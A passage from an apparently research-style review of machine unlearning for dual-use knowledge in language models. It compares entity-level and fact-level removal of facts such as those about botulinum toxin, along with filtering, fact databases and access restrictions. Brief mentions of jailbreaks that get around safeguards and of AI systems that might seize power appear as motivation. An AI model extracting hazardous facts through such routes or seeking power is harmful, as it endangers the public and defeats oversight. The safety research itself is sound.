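| LLMU (gradient ascent, mismatched answers and a retain term) | 7.3 (0%) | 3.5 (38.5%) | 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5%, 51.2% |

After RMU, the model failed completely on almost half of the adjacent questions, while its MMLU score dropped by about one point. For example, it couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry.

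The 98.7% figure was almost guaranteed to be near 100%, because Ko and colleagues kept only the latent questions on which the unlearned model had already failed as badly as possible during the search. It shows that such questions exist and that the search can find them, but it doesn't measure the rate of loss. The 45.7% for adjacent questions is more informative, because those questions were written without reference to any model's failures. With 105 questions, its 95% interval is about 36 to 55%.

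That figure may still understate the damage to the closest benign facts. Ko and colleagues started with 1,000 adjacent questions for RMU and excluded those that were invalid or that text in the forget set could help answer, which left only about a tenth. They suggest that so many were excluded because the biology papers contain a lot of benign text. For example, if a paper explains how a vaccine works before describing hazardous experiments, a question about the vaccine would be excluded. The test therefore largely left out the facts most exposed to the unlearning.

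A model may answer a question badly and still have the knowledge. Methods like RMU disturb the model's vectors on text that resembles the forget set, and adjacent questions contain keywords from that set by design. The keyword alone might cause the bad answer, much as ordinary words from the forget set can suppress harmless answers after fine-tuning. Asking the same question without the keyword would help show whether the fact is blocked or erased.

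The latent questions for RMU were no more varied in meaning than the adjacent ones. Ko and colleagues suspect that the search mostly stayed near the removed field because RMU had done little damage elsewhere. This broadly fits the RippleBench curves, where damage is largest close to the target.

They then tried to repair the holes in the LLMU model, which had unlearned general harmful content. Training it on the failed questions raised the average grade on adjacent questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of its answers to the forgotten prompts became harmful again. Training it to match the original model's predictions on those questions gave a similar grade but made 90% of its answers to the forgotten prompts harmful.

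Adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again did not solve the problem either. The retain set stayed at 817 examples and always included 100 of the 161 adjacent questions, but the share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds. After each round, the search also found new latent questions, and 87 to 95% of the answers to them received the lowest grade. The larger protected set may have shifted the damage elsewhere, as in the earlier two-weight example, though swings this large also suggest the training was unstable.

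*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of such holes in models that process both text and images.

### Harmful and benign uses of one concept

Neither keywords nor Wikipedia distance can establish whether a neighbouring question is harmless. Kale and Harris (2026) address this in *ConceptGuard* by pairing each harmful example with a benign one about the same concept. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs across 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers, which come from an existing set, and GPT-5 wrote a benign question and answer of similar length for each.

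The experiments fine-tuned a model on both halves, then unlearned the harmful half while using the benign half as the retain set. GPT-5.4 scored how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to benign questions were. Contextual separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score, so a model does well only if it gives helpful answers to benign questions and harmless answers to harmful ones.

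The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of harmful words.

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Trained on both, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
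| Trained on both, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Trained on both, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Trained on both, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on the benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

RMU removed about two thirds of the harmfulness and lowered helpfulness by only 0.07. Its separation was half that of the model never trained on the harmful answers, and about half of that shortfall came from harmful answers that remained. Gradient ascent suppressed the harmful answers more fully than RMU did, but it also suppressed most of the benign ones.

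RMU reduced helpfulness only slightly here but damaged virology knowledge in the WMDP experiments, possibly because Kale and Harris's retain set covered exactly the concepts at risk and Wikitext did not. They didn't run the same methods with an unrelated retain set, so their results can't confirm this. They also derived the test questions from the answers used in training, so a high score partly reflects memorisation. Different models wrote the two halves of the dataset, so an unlearning method could learn to tell them apart by style.

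Kale and Harris acknowledge that the overall separation score reduces to average helpfulness minus average harmfulness, because every concept has as many harmful questions as benign ones. Shuffling the pairs would therefore leave the score unchanged. Only the results for single concepts depend on the pairing, and these varied widely. On the smallest Qwen model, "automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods, but on Llama it was among the three worst for all four.

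This seems to conflict with Rinberg and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern of damage depends mostly on the method, but their curves average over 584 seeds, which would hide any differences between topics. A method can have a stable average pattern and still damage influenza research in one model and vaccine research in another.

ConceptGuard also leaves out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism. Its evidence is about harms like fraud and disinformation, so it applies to hazardous biology only by analogy.

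### Hazardous and benign facts about one pathogen

None of these tests measures whether a model can lose the dangerous facts about a virus and keep the harmless ones. RippleBench measures distance between topics, the search for knowledge holes uses shared keywords and failed answers, and ConceptGuard compares uses of a broad concept such as cybersecurity. GONE, the knowledge-graph benchmark described earlier, tests whether a model keeps other facts about the same subject, but it uses everyday facts.

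RippleBench comes closest because its questions at distance 0 are about the seed topics themselves. It has 2,466 of these questions across 503 seeds, or about five per seed, while WMDP has about two questions per topic. For a seed that names a pathogen, one could therefore compare the accuracy lost on WMDP's expert questions with the accuracy lost on the encyclopedia questions about the same pathogen.

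Biosecurity experts would first have to label the encyclopedia questions, since some may cover dual-use knowledge. The two groups would also need to be about equally difficult for the original model, because otherwise it might start failing the harder questions first, regardless of hazard. With only two expert questions per topic, the results would have to be pooled over many pathogens. They could then show whether a method separates hazardous from benign facts in general, but not whether it does so for any one virus.

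## Choosing between removing an entity and removing single facts in dual-use domains

Without a test that compares hazardous and benign facts about the same agent, developers have to choose between entity-level and fact-level removal on indirect evidence. The choice matters for agents like botulinum toxin, which is one of the most poisonous substances known but which doctors also use in tiny doses to treat muscle spasms and chronic migraine. The table shows what each kind of removal would do to a model's knowledge of the toxin if it worked perfectly.

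| Knowledge | Entity-level removal | Fact-level removal |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses and side effects | lost | kept |
| Symptoms and treatment of poisoning | lost | kept |
| Detection in food and in patients | lost | kept |
| History and arms control | lost | kept |
| Production and use as a weapon | lost | lost |
| General laboratory techniques that production relies on | kept | kept, unless someone lists them |

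Neither removing an entity, such as a toxin, nor removing single facts handles general techniques well. Textbooks cover these techniques under microbiology or biochemistry, usually without mentioning the toxin, so removing everything about the toxin leaves them in place. Removing them as single facts would also remove a lot of ordinary biology.

### Arguments for each unit

Removing an entity doesn't require a complete list of dangerous facts. Experts who write such a list will probably miss some, and the list would itself be dangerous, which is why the public release of WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions. Removing the entity also leaves fewer related facts from which someone could infer a removed one.

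In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) argues for removing even more knowledge. His list includes biology, "and in particular virology", and most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it. He is mainly worried about AI systems that might try to seize power, so he looks for knowledge that a system would find very hard to rediscover by itself. Biology qualifies, presumably because many of its facts come from experiments that reasoning can't replace.

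If developers remove all information about a toxin from a model, it can no longer give a useful answer to a doctor who asks about the toxin's side effects or a health inspector who asks about contaminated food. Roger proposes training one model and then making variants with or without certain sets of information, which could reduce this problem. A hospital could use a variant that retains information about the toxin. Developers would need a way to decide who gets which variant, so this approach combines removal with restricted access.

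Some people in online discussions of unlearning are more optimistic. They argue that the knowledge worth removing is a small part of biotechnology or chemistry, and may be self-contained enough to remove without harming useful abilities. If so, even entity-level removal deletes far more than necessary. Whether they are right depends on how much general knowledge is dual-use and whether the dangerous part can be separated at all.

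*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that some proponents of unlearning make a similar assumption when they treat whole topics, such as synthetic biology, as things a method can successfully target. A single agent is a better-defined target than a field because it has a name. But the name identifies only the text that mentions the agent, and much relevant knowledge, such as the general techniques in the table, lies outside that text.

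### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

The main theoretical objection to fact-level removal is that a model may not need the removed facts. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. They argue that a model might reconstruct an unlearned way of making a chemical from harmless chemistry it still knows, or an unlearned security exploit from basic programming concepts.

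Checking whether retained facts enable a capability is harder than checking whether they reveal a single removed fact. When a language model judged whether the retained facts about an architecture firm revealed one of its buildings, it had a known answer to check. A capability has no single answer of this kind, and the facts it requires may not be linked to the agent in a knowledge graph.

The objection also applies to entity-level removal, which it is often taken to support. Removing the entity deletes the pieces that concern the toxin but leaves those that belong to general biology. If the remaining pieces are enough to rebuild the method, the developer has lost all the medical knowledge and gained very little.

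Removing one fact that a task requires is enough to stop a model from carrying out the task, if the model can't rebuild that fact and has no other route to the same result. The best targets for fact-level removal are therefore the facts that are hardest to rebuild, such as details that researchers found only by experiment. This criterion is close to Roger's for choosing whole fields. A fact that follows from a textbook is a poor target, because the model can derive it again and removing it may damage neighbouring facts without preventing the task.

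The condition about other routes is hard to satisfy. Barez and colleagues warn that removing one synthesis could lead a model to make harmful substances from other materials instead. They argue from examples and don't measure how often models rebuild a removed capability, so the size of the risk is unknown, though it probably grows as models get better at reasoning. Roger accepts that rediscovery will become a bigger problem and does not expect removal to restrain a radically superintelligent system.

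*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a prompt can also introduce information that the model lacks. For example, someone could paste in a paper about the toxin and ask for an explanation. A model that has lost all knowledge of the toxin still has the general biology to interpret the paper, and a model that has lost only a few facts has even more background.

Broad removal can also impair a model that is supposed to recognise dangerous requests. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost its detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities and so fails to identify similar ones in new contexts. Similarly, a model with no information about botulinum toxin may fail to recognise that a question about it is dangerous, particularly if the question describes the toxin without naming it. Fact-level removal would preserve the information that the toxin is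 a poison, which is most of what the model needs to refuse.

### An agent with 40 facts

Suppose a model knows 40 facts about an agent, 4 of them hazardous and 36 benign. Entity-level removal loses all 36 benign facts, whereas fact-level removal might save some or all of them.

For fact-level removal, the closest measurements are scores for relation specificity, the share of a subject's other facts that survive an edit. Park and colleagues' test of single edits, described earlier, gave scores of 0.597 for AlphaEdit and 0.220 for MEMIT. Applied to the 36 benign facts, the expected losses are

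$$36 \times (1 - 0.597) \approx 15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 36 \times (1 - 0.220) \approx 28$$

The MEMIT score may come from a faulty run, so the loss of 28 is the less reliable figure.

Both calculations assume that removing four facts does no more damage than removing one. That holds if every edit damages the same benign facts. But if each edit damages a random share of the benign facts that remain, the share that survives four edits is $s^4$, where $s$ is the score for one edit. For AlphaEdit, this is 13%.

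| Removal | Benign facts kept | Benign facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-level | 0 | 36 |
| Fact-level at 0.597, edits damage the same facts | 21 | 15 |
| Fact-level at 0.597, edits damage facts independently | 5 | 31 |
| Fact-level at 0.220, edits damage the same facts | 8 | 28 |
| Fact-level at 0.220, edits damage facts independently | 0 | 36 |

A developer who removes four facts may therefore lose nearly as much benign knowledge as one who removes the whole entity. The actual loss is probably between the amounts implied by the two assumptions. Edits to one subject change the same vector, so they should tend to damage the same facts, but repeated edits also move that vector further from its original position.

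The four removals may also interfere with each other, as edits to one subject did in Duan and colleagues' tests. One remedy, MEMIT-Merge, solves for all the new facts together, but *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) finds that its edits are brittle when prompts are reworded. In the toxin's case, the model could lose most of its medical knowledge and still give a dangerous answer to a rephrased question.

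The model may also replace the lost facts with the edited answer. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested GPT-J on the subject's other relations after ROME had replaced facts. The model gave the edited object an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer only 3.3%. If "unknown" spread in this way after a deletion, a user who asked about treatment would see little difference from entity-level removal.

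Replacing a fact with a false one could be worse than removing it. Roger discusses training a model on documents with false information about a dangerous topic, so that it can't tell which of its facts are true. He notes that the simplest version of this approach failed and that the approach could mislead users. If a toxin is also a medicine, training a model on false information about its production could also make the model wrong about its dosage, which could hurt a patient.

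There are several reasons to doubt that the scores transfer to a hazardous agent:

- The edits mostly concern well-known people, places and organisations, and they replace facts instead of deleting them.
- The answers are short, such as a name or a city. A dangerous method may have many steps, so removing it could take more than one edit or a larger change to the model.
- A model may store the medical and hazardous facts about an agent less closely together than a celebrity's birthplace and citizenship, since they tend to come from different kinds of text. That would reduce the damage.
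- The scores describe edits at the subject's last token. Fine-tuning may not single out same-subject facts in the same way, as Kim and colleagues' experiment with invented authors suggests.

The count of 15 to 31 therefore suggests only that fact-level removal may not preserve most of what it is supposed to, which is a reason to test the agent's own benign facts before choosing that method.

### Edits confined to particular parts of the model

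Restricting fact-level removal to the components that hold the fact can improve it. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned selected components. To find the relevant layers for athletes' sports, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the model's internal vectors. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, since these layers add the sport to the athlete's vector.

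To test whether the old facts were gone, the edited models were retrained on the correct sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when the edits had targeted the components that causal tracing selects, and about 20% when they had targeted the fact-lookup layers.

These results are encouraging for the removal itself, but they provide little evidence about other facts that share the subject. The sports dataset has only one relation, so the study could not test whether an edited athlete's birthplace survived. Its other checks covered different athletes, CounterFact's neighbours and MMLU. One reason to expect damage to an athlete's other facts is that the fact-lookup layers add many attributes to the same vector.

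Finding the right layers would also be harder for hazardous facts. The probes worked because each athlete played one of three sports, but a dangerous method doesn't belong to a small set of possible answers. For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues instead traced which MLPs feed the components that extract the answer, an approach that could work for a wider range of facts.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested same-subject facts. They compared models before and after successful edits to see which components promoted the new answer, and found that most of the effect came from attention in the middle and late layers. Their method, MEGA, leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes the model's vectors around those layers while the model is answering. A separate detector checks whether a prompt falls within the scope of the edit.

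The table compares MEGA with other methods on edits that replace facts. "Other facts" are unrelated facts from CounterFact, and "same-subject" is relation specificity on popular entities from RippleEdits. Each benchmark contributed 120 edits. SAKE, an earlier method, also changes vectors, but only in the last layer.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, other facts | GPT-2 XL, same-subject | Llama-2 7B, other facts | Llama-2 7B, same-subject |
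|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| SAKE | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| MEGA | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

MEGA had the best average score on CounterFact for both models, but it preserved only about a third of the edited subject's other facts. In the 40-fact example, a score of 0.33 would mean losing 24 of the 36 benign facts. On Llama-2, MEGA did clearly worse on this measure than ROME, which doesn't use this analysis. The detector is a likely cause, because if it responds to any prompt about the subject, the steering applies to every question about that subject. MEGA also changes layers chosen for their influence on the new answer, which doesn't ensure that other answers stay the same.

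MEGA leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't remove anything from a model that other people can download, since they could run the model without MEGA.

Liu and colleagues' RETS edits at the relation instead of the subject. This preserved many more facts about the same subject but put facts with the same relation at risk. For the toxin, those would include how manufacturers produce other substances, such as ordinary medicines.

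Removing only a few facts is also difficult to verify. Roger describes a test he developed with Aghyad Deeb, which Guo and colleagues adapted for their study. The test fine-tunes the model on some of the removed facts and checks whether accuracy rises on the others. The facts have to be independent, so that learning one doesn't help the model guess another. If accuracy rises anyway, the information was still in the weights.

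On datasets of facts that models had learned in pretraining, including a filtered version of WMDP, no unlearning technique came close to halving accuracy on held-out facts after retraining. By contrast, after the researchers corrected an error in a dataset of invented birthdays, retraining could not recover the birthdays that models had learned by fine-tuning and then unlearned. Success on invented facts, like those in TOFU, may therefore overstate how well a method would remove facts about a real agent.

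With only four hazardous facts about one agent, a developer running this test would train on two and check the other two, and the two pairs would hardly be independent. The developer could test the method on a larger set of facts, but would learn little about this specific removal. Removing a whole field has the practical advantage of providing enough facts for a proper test.

### Filtering the training data

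Developers can avoid the shared-vector problem by keeping the dangerous facts out of training. A document-level filter drops any document that contains hazardous material, while a token-level filter keeps the document but excludes the hazardous passage.

Document-level and token-level filters differ in how much benign information about a subject they remove along with the dangerous facts. A review article on botulinum toxin might cover its medical uses, history and production. A document-level filter would drop all three, which is partly like entity-level removal. A token-level filter could drop only the passage on production, which is closer to fact-level removal.

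The loss from filtering documents also depends on how many documents mention a benign fact. If $m$ documents mention it and the filter drops each one independently with probability $p$, the chance of losing them all is $p^m$. When $p$ is 0.5, a fact in one document disappears half the time, and a fact in ten documents disappears about once in a thousand times. The best-known medical uses of the toxin would probably survive, but facts about a rare complication would be at greater risk.

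Repetition also helps dangerous facts get past the filter. If 20 documents describe a hazardous fact and the filter catches each with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

This overstates the chance that the model learns the fact, since one copy may not be enough. Still, it shows why a filter needs very high accuracy for facts that appear in many documents. Hazardous details that appear in few documents are easier to keep out.

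Roger considers filtering promising but expects two difficulties, which he argues for without reporting experiments. A filter may have to remove a lot before a large model can no longer guess the forbidden facts, which could harm performance on related tasks the developer wants to keep. The developer also needs to get the filtering right on the first attempt, because experiments on smaller models aren't perfectly informative about the large one.

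He suggests that developers could train a minimal base model without the specialised knowledge and then improve its abilities in selected areas. For the toxin, they could add medical text back for a clinical version and leave out passages on production. Choosing what to teach would separate the two kinds of facts, though people would still have to decide where the boundary lies.

Filtering doesn't help with an existing model unless the developer retrains it. It also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

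### Keeping facts in a database

Another design makes single facts easy to delete by storing them outside the model. During pretraining, a limited-memory language model learns to look up facts in an external database, so its weights mostly hold the ability to use language. Deleting a fact means deleting its triple from the database. Other triples about the same subject stay there, and they share no vector that the deletion could damage.

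Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether such deletions work. They tested a model with 382 million parameters on 13 databases, with six wordings of each prompt. Each deletion removed the triple and every version of it that used another name for the subject, relation or object. They then asked for the fact once with the database on and once with it off.

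If $o$ is the deleted object, and $Y_{\text{on}}$ and $Y_{\text{off}}$ are the model's answers in these two conditions, the audit separates two ways in which a fact $f$ can survive:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{off}} = o], \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{on}} = o \text{ and } Y_{\text{off}} \neq o]$$

$L$ is 1 if the answer is still in the model's weights, and $R$ is 1 if the model recovers the answer only by retrieving other entries.

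Across 12,228 deletions, the weights alone gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With the database on, the share of facts that survived by either route depended on what else the database contained:

| Database | Deleted facts still answered |
|---|---|
| Released database for the model | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Extra entries with the same subject but another object | 7.2% |
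| Extra entries that lead to the same object by another description | 13.6% |

For example, after Washington, D.C. was deleted as the capital of the United States, the model could still retrieve it as the "seat of government" of the "government of United States". Supporting facts are again the problem, but here an administrator can see the entry responsible and delete it.

In another example, the model answered "New York City" when asked for the capital, because the largest city was the closest remaining entry. The audited system returned its best match even when that match fell below its usual similarity threshold. For a question about a toxin, returning "unknown" would be safer than answering with a different fact.

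Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting entries whose vectors lie within some radius of the deleted one. That would remove more rewordings of the fact, but a large enough radius would also remove benign facts about the same subject. The amount of collateral forgetting would then depend on the radius the administrator chooses. Unlike damage to weights, this forgetting would be easy to inspect and reverse.

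The audit doesn't measure whether the model still answers questions about the retained facts, so the survival of same-subject facts is inferred from the design. The model was also small, and even with its databases intact, it gave exactly the right answer to only about 33 to 46% of questions. It is unclear whether a model large enough to reason well about biology would keep as few facts in its weights. The audit also covers only single facts, not the combination of several into a method.

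### Leaving the knowledge in place and restricting access

A developer can also keep the whole entity in the model and control who gets answers about it. A classifier can block dangerous questions or answers, and tiered access can give verified specialists a less restricted version of the model. Barez and colleagues argue that dual-use knowledge needs this kind of control because whether a fact is safe to share depends on the context. For example, a security professional may need details of a vulnerability that would be dangerous to give to someone else.

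Restricting access leaves all 36 benign facts intact in the model, but it can make some unavailable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 questions about an agent is hazardous, and that a classifier blocks 95% of the hazardous questions and 2% of the benign ones. It would block about 20 benign questions for every hazardous one, but people with benign questions would still get answers 98% of the time. If fact-level removal instead lost 15 of the 36 facts, and people asked about all 36 equally often, they would get answers 58% of the time. A developer can also correct a mistaken block without retraining the model.

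This approach leaves the hazardous facts in the model. Roger points out that new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, could extract them. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the classifier. A difficulty with tiered access, raised in the comments under Roger's post, is that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker. People inside the company may misuse the model too.

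### Questions to ask before choosing

These questions can help a developer decide which unit to remove, or whether to remove anything:

1. Do the model's users need the benign facts about the agent? If hardly anyone does, entity-level removal costs little and avoids the need for a complete list. Medical uses, diagnosis and treatment all count in favour of fact-level removal or restricted access.
2. Can experts list the dangerous facts? If not, fact-level removal will miss some, and entity-level removal is the better choice among the two.
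3. Could the model rebuild those facts from what remains? If it could do so from general biology, neither unit is enough. If it would need other facts about the agent, entity-level removal has an advantage. Facts that are hard to rebuild from anything else are the best candidates for fact-level removal.
4. Will other people have the weights? If so, access restrictions won't hold, and the developer needs removal or filtering. If the model stays on the developer's servers, restrictions can protect the benign facts better than either kind of removal.
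5. Is the model already trained? If not, filtering passages or keeping facts in a database may separate the two kinds of knowledge more cleanly than changing the weights later.
6. How many benign facts about this agent survive a trial removal? If fact-level removal loses most of them, it has nearly the same cost as entity-level removal and may leave more of the hazard behind.

The last answer can change the decision even when the others favour fact-level removal. Let $V$ be the value of all the benign facts about the agent and $s$ the share that fact-level removal keeps. Let $H$ be the harm if someone obtains the hazardous knowledge from the model, and $p_f$ and $p_e$ the chances of this after fact-level and entity-level removal. Ignoring damage to other subjects, fact-level removal is better if

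$$sV > (p_f - p_e)H$$

Nobody can put precise numbers on $V$ and $H$, but the inequality shows how the choice depends on them and on $s$. If repeated edits reduce $s$ from 0.597 to 0.127, as in the 40-fact example, fact-level removal can justify only about a fifth as much extra risk. For an agent that could kill many people, $H$ is so large that even a small difference between the two chances may favour removing the entity. But if retraining or a new prompt can recover the hazardous facts after either removal, the two chances are almost the same, and removing the entity loses the benign facts while adding very little safety.

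A hospital assistant that runs on the developer's servers should keep its medical knowledge of botulinum toxin, with restrictions on questions about production. The choice is harder for a model intended for public download. If that model has not been trained yet, filtering out the passages on production while keeping the medical text is worth trying first. If it already exists, the developer should try fact-level removal, then test whether the model still knows the hazardous facts and the toxin's medical facts. Entity-level removal becomes the better choice if the hazardous facts can still be recovered after fact-level removal and tests show that they can't be after entity-level removal.
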